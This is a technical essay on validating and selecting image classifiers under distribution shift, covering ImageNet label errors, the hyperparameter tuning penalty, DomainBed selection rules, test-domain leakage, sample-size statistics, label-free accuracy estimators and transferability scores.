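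Corrections to ImageNet's labels are themselves open to dispute. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new labels with ReaL, a re-annotation from 2020. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new annotation and 15.7% according to ReaL, and the two disagree about 14% of the images. ReaL's figure is higher largely because its raters accepted no class for 6% of the images. Among images for which they accepted at least one class, the error rate is closer to 10%. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found the original label missing from ReaL's accepted classes in 49 of 473 such images.

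As with ImageNot's noisy labels, purely random errors would not change the networks' expected order, and a 12% error rate would shrink a true gap of 0.5 points only to 0.44. Real labelling errors affect the networks less evenly, as the rescoring by Volkov and colleagues shows.

| Network | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 |
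| EffNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74 | 88.99 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49 | 87.69 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82 | 88.43 |
| SigLIP | 84.87 | 87.86 |

The new scoring accepts any class present in the image, which tends to raise every score. But the three SigLIP networks, which learned from captions, gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points, while the others gained 1.2 or less. So 4 of the 21 pairs change order, and in each a SigLIP network overtakes EffNetV2 or DINOv3. EVA-02 stays first, so choosing the best network by the old labels gives the same result here.

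A likely reason is that networks trained on ImageNet's labels also learn patterns in how its images were labelled. Some of the accuracy gained by tuning on ImageNet may then come from predicting which of several objects in an image was given the label, a skill that users with other images don't need.

Wrong labels are also concentrated among the images that strong networks still miss. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels on the validation set and found 1,892 images for which none of them predicted the original label. Of those with a clear new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label. If a hyperparameter setting gains its last few tenths of a point on such images, the classifier may have become better at reproducing labelling errors.

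Correcting the labels leaves broad rankings largely intact. Guo rescored 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier CLIP model could not classify, using only the images that came from ImageNet and contained one of its classes. The old and new rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.93, so about 3.5% of pairs changed order, and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. The candidates in a hyperparameter search usually differ much less in accuracy than those 103 models, so wrong labels could reorder a larger share of pairs.

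## How one validation set can bias a comparison between methods

Tuning a method's settings on ImageNet can leave it several points less accurate on other images than it could be. In a comparison between two methods, these losses may cancel out, or they may fall mainly on one method and change which one appears better.

### The tuning penalty

Let a(m, h, d) be the accuracy of method m with settings h on dataset d, and let h_m be the settings that ImageNet validation picks for m. The tuning penalty of m on target d is

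P(m, d) = max_h a(m, h, d) − a(m, h_m, d),

the best accuracy that m can reach on the target minus the accuracy it gets with ImageNet's settings. It is the selection regret when the candidates are settings of one method, so it cannot be negative.

Suppose a paper tunes methods A and B on ImageNet and tests both on d. The lead it reports for A is

reported lead = true lead − (P(A, d) − P(B, d)),

where the true lead is A's best accuracy minus B's. Only the difference between the penalties distorts the comparison. In an invented case, B is truly 3 points better than A but has a much larger penalty.

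| Method | Best target accuracy (%) | Tuning penalty | Accuracy with ImageNet's settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.5 | 69.5 |
| B | 73 | 5 | 68 |

The paper would report A as 1.5 points better. If tuning on ImageNet instead lowered both methods' accuracy by 5 points, A would score 65% and B 68%, and the paper would report the correct 3-point gap. Evidence that ImageNet tuning lowers one method's accuracy by 5 points therefore doesn't show that comparisons tuned on ImageNet are wrong.

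Saikia and colleagues measured how much two few-shot classifiers gain from validation on the target domain. These gains roughly estimate how much accuracy each classifier loses when it is validated on ImageNet alone. The two classifiers' estimates differ by 2.3 points on Omniglot and by 0.7 points on both Quick Draw and Birds, and these differences could be due to chance.

Whether the reported result is misleading also depends on the reader. Someone with no labelled target images cannot find B's best settings, so they would get 68% from B and 69.5% from A, and should choose A. But the result is misleading for a user who can tune on labelled target images, and for a researcher deciding which method to develop further.

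### Which methods lose most

Suppose that accuracy falls with the square of the distance from the best settings, and that each setting acts independently. Then

P(m, d) = Σᵢ kᵢ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the distance between the best value of setting i on ImageNet and its best value on the target, and kᵢ measures how sharply accuracy falls when that setting is wrong. If the best learning rate on the target is ten times the best one on ImageNet, and distance is measured in factors of ten, then s = 1. A method with k = 5 loses 5 points and a method with k = 0.5 loses half a point, as in the table. Ten settings that each cost half a point also add up to 5.

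A method is therefore vulnerable to this bias if it has many settings that affect accuracy, or a few whose best values change from one domain to another. Having many settings is not a problem if they hardly affect accuracy.

In Meta-Dataset, this bias seems most likely to affect the methods that train on each episode's labelled images. Triantafillou and colleagues used ImageNet to tune the size and number of these training steps for MAML and Proto-MAML, and the optimiser and number of steps for the Finetune baseline. These settings control how much the network adapts to the new images, and traffic signs probably require more adaptation than unfamiliar animals do. Prototypical networks have no such settings, so validating on ImageNet may have favoured them on distant datasets, although the Meta-Dataset results cannot confirm this.

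### MAML and the range of the search

A low score can also come from a search that never tried good settings. MAML's result in Meta-Dataset first suffered from this. The problem was the inner learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps that MAML takes on an episode's labelled images. (The experiments used first-order MAML, a cheaper approximation, because the full method often ran out of memory.)

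In the original search, the best inner learning rate was 0.01. After the paper was accepted, a colleague suggested larger values. Triantafillou and colleagues repeated the search with a wider range, and the best rate on ImageNet validation was then about 0.1. The table gives accuracy after training on ImageNet alone.

| Test images | Rate 0.01 (%) | Rate about 0.1 (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36.09 | 45.51 | 9.4 |
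| Omniglot | 38.67 | 55.55 | 16.9 |
| Aircraft | 34.50 | 56.24 | 21.7 |
| Birds | 49.10 | 63.61 | 14.5 |
| Textures | 56.50 | 68.04 | 11.5 |
| Quick Draw | 27.24 | 43.96 | 16.7 |
| Fungi | 23.50 | 32.10 | 8.6 |
| Flowers | 66.42 | 81.74 | 15.3 |
| Traffic Signs | 33.23 | 50.93 | 17.7 |
| MSCOCO | 27.52 | 35.30 | 7.8 |

Accuracy rose on all ten datasets, by an average of 14.5 points on the nine other than ImageNet. MAML moved from sixth to fourth of the seven methods on ImageNet. When trained on all eight datasets, it moved from last place (52.8%) to first (76.4%) on Aircraft.

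These changes are larger than any that Saikia and colleagues obtained by changing the validation images, but validating on ImageNet did not cause them. Validation on ImageNet selected the better value as soon as the search included it. Validating on aircraft would not have found that value in the first search, because that search included none of the larger rates.

Giving every method the same range of learning rates is not enough to prevent the problem. Triantafillou and colleagues also reran Proto-MAML with the wider range, and its best rates were only 0.0054 after training on ImageNet and 0.02 after training on all eight datasets. They suggest that Proto-MAML starts from a better last layer and so needs smaller steps. A shared range that stopped at 0.02 would have included Proto-MAML's best rates but severely hurt the performance of the closely related MAML.

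### The Finetune baseline

Unequal effort can similarly distort a comparison. Luo and colleagues argue that few-shot research underrated plain fine-tuning for two reasons, neither involving the validation images.

In Meta-Dataset, each method came with its own trained network, so a difference in scores could come from the network or from the way the method used it. Later papers made this worse by giving their own adaptation methods stronger networks while reusing the benchmark's old Finetune scores.

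The other was the learning rate. Earlier studies usually searched for a single rate for the whole network. Luo and colleagues searched for one rate for the new last layer, which starts untrained, and another for the pre-trained layers before it. The best rate for the pre-trained layers was usually much smaller, and using two rates raised accuracy considerably.

They then compared adaptation methods on the same 25 trained networks, using episodes with five classes and five labelled images per class. Fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy with 24 of them. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, it scored 84.9%, compared with 84.1% for task-specific adapters and 79.0% for class averages. The lead over adapters is small, but earlier papers had presented them as a remedy for overfitting in plain fine-tuning.

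### DomainBed

The most thorough attempt to equalise tuning comes from research on domain generalisation. In this field, a network trains on several domains with the same classes, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is then tested on a domain it has not seen, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test programme called DomainBed, with fourteen training methods and seven datasets. They compared three rules for choosing settings:

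- Training-domain validation holds back 20% of the images from each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on all of these images together.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a copy of the network without each training domain in turn, tests it on the missing domain and averages the results. It then retrains on all the training domains with the best settings.
- Test-domain validation, also called the oracle, picks the settings that do best on held-back images from the test domain itself.

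Training-domain validation is the closest of the three to validating on ImageNet, because both rely on the assumption that settings that work on the source will work on the target.

For every method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings. They tuned shared settings, such as the learning rate, separately for each method. They repeated the entire study three times with new draws so that their error bars would include the random variation from the search. In total, they trained 58,000 models.

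The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the plain training method that pools the images from all domains and minimises the average error. With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy over four standard benchmarks, while the best published competitor for each benchmark averaged 81.6%. Part of ERM's strength came from the network, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, since some earlier papers had used the smaller ResNet-18.

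Across all seven datasets, ERM averaged 66.6% with training-domain validation, and the best method, CORAL, averaged 67.5%. CORAL makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across domains. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL led by 1.8 points, 65.0% to 63.2%, which contradicts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conclusion that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

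### Measured penalties in DomainBed

DomainBed applied several selection rules to the same methods, so its results can be used to estimate the tuning penalty. The table shows accuracy under the oracle minus accuracy under training-domain validation. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of red and blue digits, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs from four locations.

| Method | Colored MNIST, training-domain / oracle (%) | Penalty | Terra Incognita, training-domain / oracle (%) | Penalty |
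|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 / 57.8 | 6.3 | 46.1 / 53.0 | 6.9 |
| CORAL | 51.5 / 58.6 | 7.1 | 47.6 / 52.8 | 5.2 |
| IRM | 52.0 / 67.7 | 15.7 | 47.6 / 50.5 | 2.9 |
| SagNet | 51.7 / 58.2 | 6.5 | 48.6 / 52.5 | 3.9 |
| Group DRO | 52.1 / 61.1 | 9.0 | 43.2 / 52.4 | 9.2 |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow the same final classifier to work best in every domain. On Colored MNIST, it leads ERM by only 0.5 points under training-domain validation but by 9.9 points under oracle validation. Switching to oracle validation therefore raises IRM's accuracy by 9.4 points more than ERM's.

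Colored MNIST shows the cause clearly. In two of its three domains, colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, but in the third it points to the wrong label nine times in ten. When the third domain is the test domain, the validation images have the same misleading link between colour and label as the training images. Validation therefore favours settings that rely on colour, and all fourteen methods score about 10% on the test domain. IRM has settings that partly avoid this, but validation on these images doesn't favour them.

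On the camera-trap photographs, IRM has the smallest penalty in the table. The penalty therefore depends on the target dataset as well as the method, so a penalty measured on one dataset cannot be used to correct scores on another. On the same photographs, SagNet leads ERM by 2.5 points under training-domain validation and trails it by 0.5 under oracle validation, but ERM's training-domain score is too uncertain for this reversal to be strong evidence. On Office-Home, a dataset of household and office objects in four styles, ERM and CORAL each score within 0.3 points of their oracle result, so the choice of validation images hardly affects their scores.

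These estimates are rough. The oracle selection covered only 20 combinations of settings, so it may have missed better ones. It was also limited to the final version of each network, without early stopping, which is why its score is sometimes slightly lower than that of training-domain validation.

### Is an equal search a fair search?

The same number of draws can cover one method's settings much better than another's. On photographs, ERM has four settings to search. DANN, which trains a second network to detect an image's domain and learns features that make detection harder, has about a dozen. Suppose a method works well only if every setting falls in the right half of its range. With four settings, one draw in 16 succeeds, so 20 draws have a 72% chance of including a success. With twelve settings, one draw in 4,096 succeeds, and the chance for 20 draws falls to 0.5%.

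Real methods need less searching, since many settings hardly matter. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that using more than 20 draws did not significantly improve their results. They also point out that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a zero weight on an extra penalty term. If the search included those settings, such a method's best accuracy could not be lower than ERM's. When it scores below ERM, the shortfall must come from the search, the selection rule or chance.

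*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that DomainBed may understate how well many existing methods perform, because misleading cues in the validation images lead to bad choices. The Colored MNIST results support this for IRM. However, if researchers chose a method's settings on the test domain, its published score is not a good standard for judging how much DomainBed understates its performance.

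Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz answer such objections by arguing that choosing settings requires an assumption about how the test images relate to the training images, so a method is incomplete until its designers specify a selection rule. On this view, IRM with training-domain validation and IRM with a better rule are different methods, and IRM's designers need to find a rule that works without test labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also accept that their negative result holds only for the methods, datasets and searches they used.

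In DomainBed, every network for photographs starts from weights trained with ImageNet labels, so the "unseen" domain may resemble images the network has already learned from. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) challenges this setup and recommends starting from self-supervised weights instead and testing each trained network on several domains. It also warns that information about the test domain can still leak in through the hyperparameter search space. For example, a researcher who has seen earlier test results can centre a search range on the values that did well.

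Many later papers follow DomainBed only in part. *Learn to Preserve and Diversify* (2024) does not tune the learning rate, dropout or weight decay, but tries three values of its own method's main setting. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) also fixes the shared settings and tunes the weights of its own two penalty terms. This saves computing time, but a default learning rate may suit one method better than another. DomainBed's separate searches were meant to prevent this.

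### Selecting on the test domain

Choosing settings on the test domain removes most of the tuning penalty but creates the opposite bias, because a method with more settings has more chances to fit the particular test images. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) gives this as a reason not to compare methods by oracle scores, and notes that training tricks such as warm-up and weight averaging add further chances to fit.

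Suppose two methods have a true accuracy of 70% whatever their settings, and each measured accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. One team tries 5 settings, the other tries 50, and each reports its best score on the same images it used to choose. The expected scores are about 71.2% and 72.2%, so the second method appears a point better only because its team tried more settings. Scoring the chosen networks on fresh images from the test domain would remove this inflation, but a user without labels from that domain still could not have chosen those settings.

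The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) identifies this kind of leakage in the paper that introduced Representation Self-Challenging (RSC). RSC makes a network learn without the features it relies on most. Its designers compared several ways of choosing which features to drop on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracy was 81.1% when they dropped features at random, 82.0% when they dropped the most active ones and 82.9% when they used gradients to choose. They adopted the gradient-based version, but they had measured these accuracies on the domains that were supposed to be unseen.

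RSC's published accuracy on PACS with a ResNet-50 was 87.8%. In DomainBed, it scored 85.2% with training-domain validation, slightly below ERM's 85.5%, and 86.2% with oracle selection. Selection on test data may explain part of the drop, but the two studies also used different implementations.

DomainBed limits oracle selection to one evaluation on the test domain per combination of settings. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that without some such limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. They do not accept even the limited version as a valid benchmark, and they ask researchers to label oracle results clearly. As recently as 2025, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* selected its settings on the test domain and compared the process to consulting an oracle.

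*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends selecting models on target images on the grounds that few people would deploy a network without first checking it on some. That is a fair description of careful deployment, but a user with labelled target images could also train on them, so a method that needs them for selection should be compared with fine-tuning on the same images. The paper also reports results under training-domain validation. To save time, it drew only 5 combinations of settings per method instead of 20, which lowers the chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations from 64% to 23%.

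*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) criticises few-shot studies that give a method only a few labelled images for learning but choose its settings on a large validation set from the target domain. This "validation set illusion" favours methods that need careful tuning, because their settings are chosen using labels that users would not have.

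### What a paper has to report

To check a comparison, a reader needs to know which images were used to choose each method's settings, and whether any of those images came from the test domain. The same applies to informal choices, such as the design decisions in the RSC paper. A paper that compares methods should also name the network and pre-training data used for every score, including scores copied from earlier work.

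A paper comparing methods should list the settings it searched for each method, their ranges, the number of combinations tried and the values chosen. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) provides much of this, giving the search ranges for its own method and reporting 20 combinations with three random starts each, using training-domain validation. If a chosen value lies at the edge of its range, better values may lie beyond it, and researchers should widen the search before drawing conclusions about the method.

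Researchers can see how much of a method's lead could be luck by repeating the whole search for settings. Repeating only the final training run isn't enough, because every run then uses the settings that one search happened to find.

Readers can work out the tuning penalties only if a paper publishes the source and target accuracy of every combination tried for every method, not just the winners. They could then apply a different selection rule to the same runs and check whether the leading method still leads. The researchers have already trained these networks, so the only extra work is testing the rejected ones on the target images.

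## What to validate on instead, and what each choice costs

### A small labelled sample from the target

The most direct alternative to ImageNet is a random sample of labelled target images. The user adapts each candidate to the target if necessary, tests it on the sample and keeps the most accurate one. For a network with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.8 points with 200 images and 1.3 points with 1,000. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so an estimate from 200 images has a range of roughly 74% to 86%.

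Testing both networks on the same images (a paired test) again makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one network is right on 10% of 200 shared images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.0 if each network had its own 200 images. Detecting a true 3-point lead 80% of the time at the 5% significance level takes about 870 shared images, or about 2,800 per network with separate samples.

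The images on which only one network is right also give a simple test. If A alone is right on 14 of the 200 images and B alone on 6, A leads by 4 points. Two equally good networks would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

A user who has to pick one of two networks doesn't need the measured gap between them to be statistically significant. If the true gap is g and the standard error of the measured gap is s, the user picks the worse network with probability Φ(−g/s), so the expected loss of accuracy is gΦ(−g/s). This never exceeds 0.17s, because large gaps usually show up in the sample and a wrong choice loses little when the gap is small. With 200 images, the expected loss is at most 0.4 points. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy lost 5 points on Fang and colleagues' camera-trap images, although that choice was among 14 networks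 rather than two.

Picking the top scorer inflates its score much more on a small sample than on ImageNet. If 20 networks are equally good and each pair differs as above, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is until the user tests it on fresh images. Redrawing the sample with replacement many times shows how stable the choice is. In a contest that Freiesleben and Zezulka describe, 160 models predicted outcomes in teenagers' lives from survey data, and redrawing the test data changed the winner for school grades more than half the time.

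These calculations assume independent images. If 1,000 photographs come from 20 cameras, 50 from each, and a network's errors on photographs from the same camera correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The sample then gives about as much information as 170 independent photographs. Labelling 10 photographs from each of 100 cameras would be much more informative. A sample from this year's cameras can also mislead if next year's cameras are in different places.

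Labelling takes expert time in fields such as pathology, and every image held back for validation is one fewer for training.

### Combining several datasets

A user who doesn't know the target domain can validate on labelled datasets from several other domains. Many are free, but the user has to adapt every candidate classifier to each dataset and test it there. The user also needs a rule for combining the scores, and which classifier comes first can depend on the rule, as in this invented example.

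| Network | Sketches (%) | Satellite images (%) | Tissue slides (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Normalised accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 | 95 | **88.3** | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 50 | 94 | 99 | 81.0 | 0.67 | **1.67** |
| C | 68 | 93 | 98 | 86.3 | **0.70** | 2.00 |

Normalised accuracy rescales the results on each dataset linearly, so that the worst network gets 0 and the best gets 1. A has the highest mean accuracy because it leads by a wide margin on sketches. B has the best average rank because it comes first on two datasets, and C has the highest normalised accuracy because it is never far behind the best network.

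Mean accuracy suits a user who expects equal numbers of each kind of image and cares equally about every error. If 80% of future images will be satellite images, the satellite dataset should have 80% of the weight. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that a large gain on one dataset can decide which model has the highest mean. With ten datasets, a developer whose model trails by 1 point on average can take the lead by raising its accuracy on a single dataset by just over 10 points.

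Ranks help when scores have different units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of varied image tasks, averages ranks for this reason. *What are the best systems?* (2022) showed with language benchmarks that multiplying one task's scores by a constant can change the order of systems based on mean scores, but not the order based on ranks. This advantage matters less for accuracies, which share a unit. Ranks also ignore the size of the gaps, so in the example, B's two 1-point leads over C outweigh an 18-point deficit on sketches.

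Average rank also depends on which other networks are compared, a problem that *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) sets out to avoid. Suppose two weak networks join the example, scoring 60% and 61% on sketches and coming last on the other datasets. B falls from third to fifth on sketches, its average rank worsens to 2.33, and C wins with 2.00, although neither B's nor C's scores have changed. Normalised accuracy can also depend on which networks are compared, unless the scale has fixed ends such as chance accuracy and 100%.

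The choice of datasets also affects how much each kind of image counts. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the example of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, where two tasks use the same artificial scenes, so those scenes count twice in a simple mean. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), which introduced the suite, compared the mean with several alternatives, including the geometric mean and average rank, and found that they gave similar rankings of the models. The agreement with average rank was somewhat weaker when each task had only 1,000 labelled images. The rule for combining scores may therefore matter little for a large suite, but a user with three datasets should choose it before seeing the scores.

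Averaging has the drawbacks that Meta-Dataset's designers feared, and validating on a mixture gained Saikia and colleagues only 0.9 points over validating on ImageNet.

### Holding out whole domains

To find out how well a choice of validation datasets works on an unfamiliar domain, a user can leave out one dataset, choose a network using the others and measure the regret on the one left out. Once all the scores are available, repeating this for every dataset requires no further training or evaluation of the networks.

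In the example, a user who leaves out sketches and chooses by mean accuracy picks B, which is 30 points worse than A on sketches. If the user leaves out either of the other datasets instead, they pick A, with a regret of 4 points each time. The average regret is 12.7 points, compared with 5.8 for picking at random. Accuracy on two of these datasets is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for the third, and the user has little reason to trust the three for choosing a model for a fourth.

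Holding out domains takes more computation when they also supply the training images. With k domains and s combinations of settings, the user has to train k × s networks instead of s. The extra computation may not help. In DomainBed, plain training did worse with validation on held-out domains than with ordinary validation on the training domains. Each network trained on fewer domains during the search, which may favour different settings. The estimate is also noisy, because four domains give a sample size of four, however many images they contain.

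### Does success on one shifted test predict success on another?

Validation on substitute datasets works only if networks that do well on one unfamiliar domain tend to do well on others. A high correlation between scores on two shifted test sets doesn't establish this, because a network that does better in distribution will often do better on both.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed this common cause using partial correlation. They fine-tuned a model and measured its accuracy at several points t during training, both in distribution (sₜ) and on each shifted test d (sₜᵈ). For each test, they fitted a curve fᵈ that predicts shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and computed what the curve left over:

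eₜᵈ = sₜᵈ − fᵈ(sₜ).

This remainder is the same kind of quantity as effective robustness. The partial correlation of two tests is the correlation between their remainders. With straight-line fits, it equals

(r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √((1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with in-distribution accuracy. If r₁₂ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.9, the partial correlation is −0.01/0.19, or about −0.05. The apparently strong relation between the tests then comes entirely from in-distribution accuracy.

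Boglioni and colleagues studied language models, not image classifiers. They tested models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found no general pattern in how test results correlated. Two tests could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. One OPT model averaged 86.0% on one shifted test and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another.

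These results come from different points in one model's training, so they are more useful for deciding when to stop training than for choosing a network. Fang and colleagues' regression on image networks is more encouraging, because scores on other real-world datasets provided information that ImageNet accuracy did not. A user should still check whether this holds for their own networks and domains.

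### Suites for one field and the case for a score

If the field is known, a user can validate on a suite of datasets from it, such as BioBench for ecology. The datasets are already labelled, and scores for networks are often published. But a suite's average can hide large differences between its tasks, such as the 12-point gap on fungi for BioBench's overall winner.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from psychological testing for deciding how far such a score reflects performance on a task. The user states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions that would make it valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

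Suppose a wildlife agency wants to conclude from a camera-trap suite that network A will count the deer in its reserve more accurately than network B. The suite must have enough images, and they must be independent of both networks and randomly sampled from a defined population. A must also outperform B on related datasets and under other reasonable performance measures.

The suite must then represent the agency's task. If its pictures each show one animal, it doesn't test counting herds, and if none were taken in snow, it doesn't cover the reserve's winter. The performance measure matters too. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet's top-5 accuracy, which accepts any five guesses that include the right label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct, while five guesses that include two other schnauzers and an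 Irish terrier but not the miniature schnauzer count as wrong.

If the score is used to make a decision, the decision rule also has to account for how serious each kind of error is, treat relevant groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects. For example, an agency that sets hunting quotas from the counts might care more about overestimates than underestimates, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

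Broader conclusions need more of these conditions. If the agency had a random labelled sample from the reserve itself, it could skip the argument about related datasets, which is often the weakest part.

### Unlabelled target images

Many users have plenty of target images but no labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use them when the classes stay the same. The agreement of two networks is the share of images to which they give the same label, so nobody needs to know the right one. The method has four steps:

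1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source images.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the source images and on the unlabelled target images.
3. Convert both agreements to the probit scale and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
4. If the line fits well, put each network's source accuracy into the same equation to estimate its target accuracy.

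The last step relies on a regularity that has been observed but not fully explained. Where accuracies before and after a shift lie on a line, agreements between neural networks usually lie on nearly the same line. For ImageNetV2, the line fitted to agreements is 0.972z − 0.274 and the line fitted to accuracies is 0.946z − 0.309, where z is the ImageNet agreement or accuracy on the probit scale. For an ImageNet accuracy of 80% (z = 0.84), the agreement line predicts 70.7% on ImageNetV2, and the accuracy line, which requires labels, predicts 68.7%.

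The method also warns of some failures. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a user could see without labels that the line was unreliable. The average error of the estimates was 5.5 points there, compared with 1.3 on newer satellite images. (These figures are for a refined version, which also uses each network's own agreements with the others.)

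The simple version adds little beyond this warning for choosing a network. It uses the same rising line to predict every network's target accuracy from its source accuracy, so the network with the highest source accuracy always has the highest predicted target accuracy. It is mainly useful for estimating how high the target accuracy will be. It also requires networks that can already predict the target classes, so it cannot relate accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes to accuracy on five grades of eye disease.

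*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, two of them text. It measured how well each method ranked the models, and the table gives Spearman's ρ for three of the methods. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals source accuracy, then uses the share of target images above it as the estimate of target accuracy. The nuclear norm is high when a network's predictions are confident and spread over many classes.

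| Target images | Agreement | ATC | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.926 | 0.742 | 0.325 |
| fMoW (satellite) | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.716 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.103 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.440 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.632 |
| CheXpert (X-rays of ill women) | −0.530 | 0.052 | 0.327 |
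| Average of all 29 datasets | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The near-perfect values on ImageNetV2 are little help in choosing a network, because ImageNet accuracy already ranks networks almost perfectly there. The estimators are weakest on wildlife and medical images, where a user most needs an alternative to ImageNet accuracy. Negative values mean that choosing by the estimator would tend to favour worse networks. Networks that share a misleading cue can agree with each other and be highly confident even when they are wrong.

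The best estimator also depends on the networks compared. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve label-free scores and found the nuclear norm the most reliable overall. Its ρ was 0.939 on ImageNetV2 and 0.876 on iWildCam, against 0.260 and 0.103 in ODP-Bench, which used a different pool of networks. One possible explanation is that training choices such as label smoothing change a network's confidence without changing its accuracy much, which would affect some pools more than others.

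Newer estimators have not removed the uncertainty. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy from a network's raw scores before they are turned into probabilities. The average errors of its two versions ranged from 0.3 points on birds with mismatched backgrounds to 7.3 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a network's predictions with CLIP's and uses the result in place of labels. Its average error across the datasets tested was 6.5 points, against 6.7 for the next best method.

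A small labelled sample of target images can measure accuracy as well as these estimators do. An accuracy estimate from a random sample is off by about 0.8 standard errors on average, so roughly 25 labelled images match a 6.5-point error for a network with 80% accuracy, and about 40 do for one with 50%. Matching the agreement method's 2-point error on ImageNetV2 would take about 240. It is therefore usually worth labelling a few dozen target images, where possible, before relying on an estimator.

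### Transferability scores

Transferability scores are useful when the user has labelled target images but not enough computing time to fine-tune every candidate. Each network turns the images into features once, and a formula measures how well those features fit the labels. LogME, a widely used score, measures how probable the labels are under a linear model of the features, averaged over possible weights instead of using only the best ones. The averaging lowers the score when the features fit the labels well only with one particular set of weights.

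Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) argue in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* that the usual test of transferability scores is too easy. It compares 11 ImageNet-trained networks, most of them ResNets or DenseNets of different sizes, and ResNet-152 comes first on 8 of 10 target datasets. They ranked the networks in one fixed order for every target, mostly from larger to smaller. This order's weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to the top places, averaged 0.91 over six datasets. LogME, the best of the six scores, averaged 0.57.

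Singh and colleagues designed the fixed order to exploit the benchmark's stable ranking, so 0.91 probably overstates what a user could achieve without seeing the results. But if a fixed order can do well on this benchmark, doing well on it is poor evidence that a score adapts to the target. When they removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

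An ImageNet ranking also puts models in the same order for every target. The comparison of transferability scores used six target datasets, covering everyday photographs, aircraft, food, pets and textures. These are much like the web-scraped datasets on which Kornblith and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicts fine-tuned accuracy well. The comparison therefore doesn't show how transferability scores perform on camera-trap images or medical scans, where ImageNet accuracy predicts performance less well.

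The size of a LogME score is also hard to interpret. On the pets dataset, a difference of 0.09 could mean a gap of 0.5 or 2.5 points in accuracy. A linear probe takes little more compute and gives a result in percentage points. Neither method fully predicts accuracy after fine-tuning, so a user with enough compute should fine-tune the two or three leading candidates and compare them on held-back target images.

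### Choosing a scheme

| Situation | Validation scheme | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target known, 1,000 labelled images to spare | Compare all candidates on the same random sample, then test the winner on fresh images | Labelling time; related images make the sample less informative |
| Target known, about 200 labelled images to spare | Compare a few very different candidates on the same images | Gaps of 2 or 3 points remain uncertain |
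| Target known, only a few labels per class | Choose settings on related datasets and keep the target labels for training | The best settings may differ on the target |
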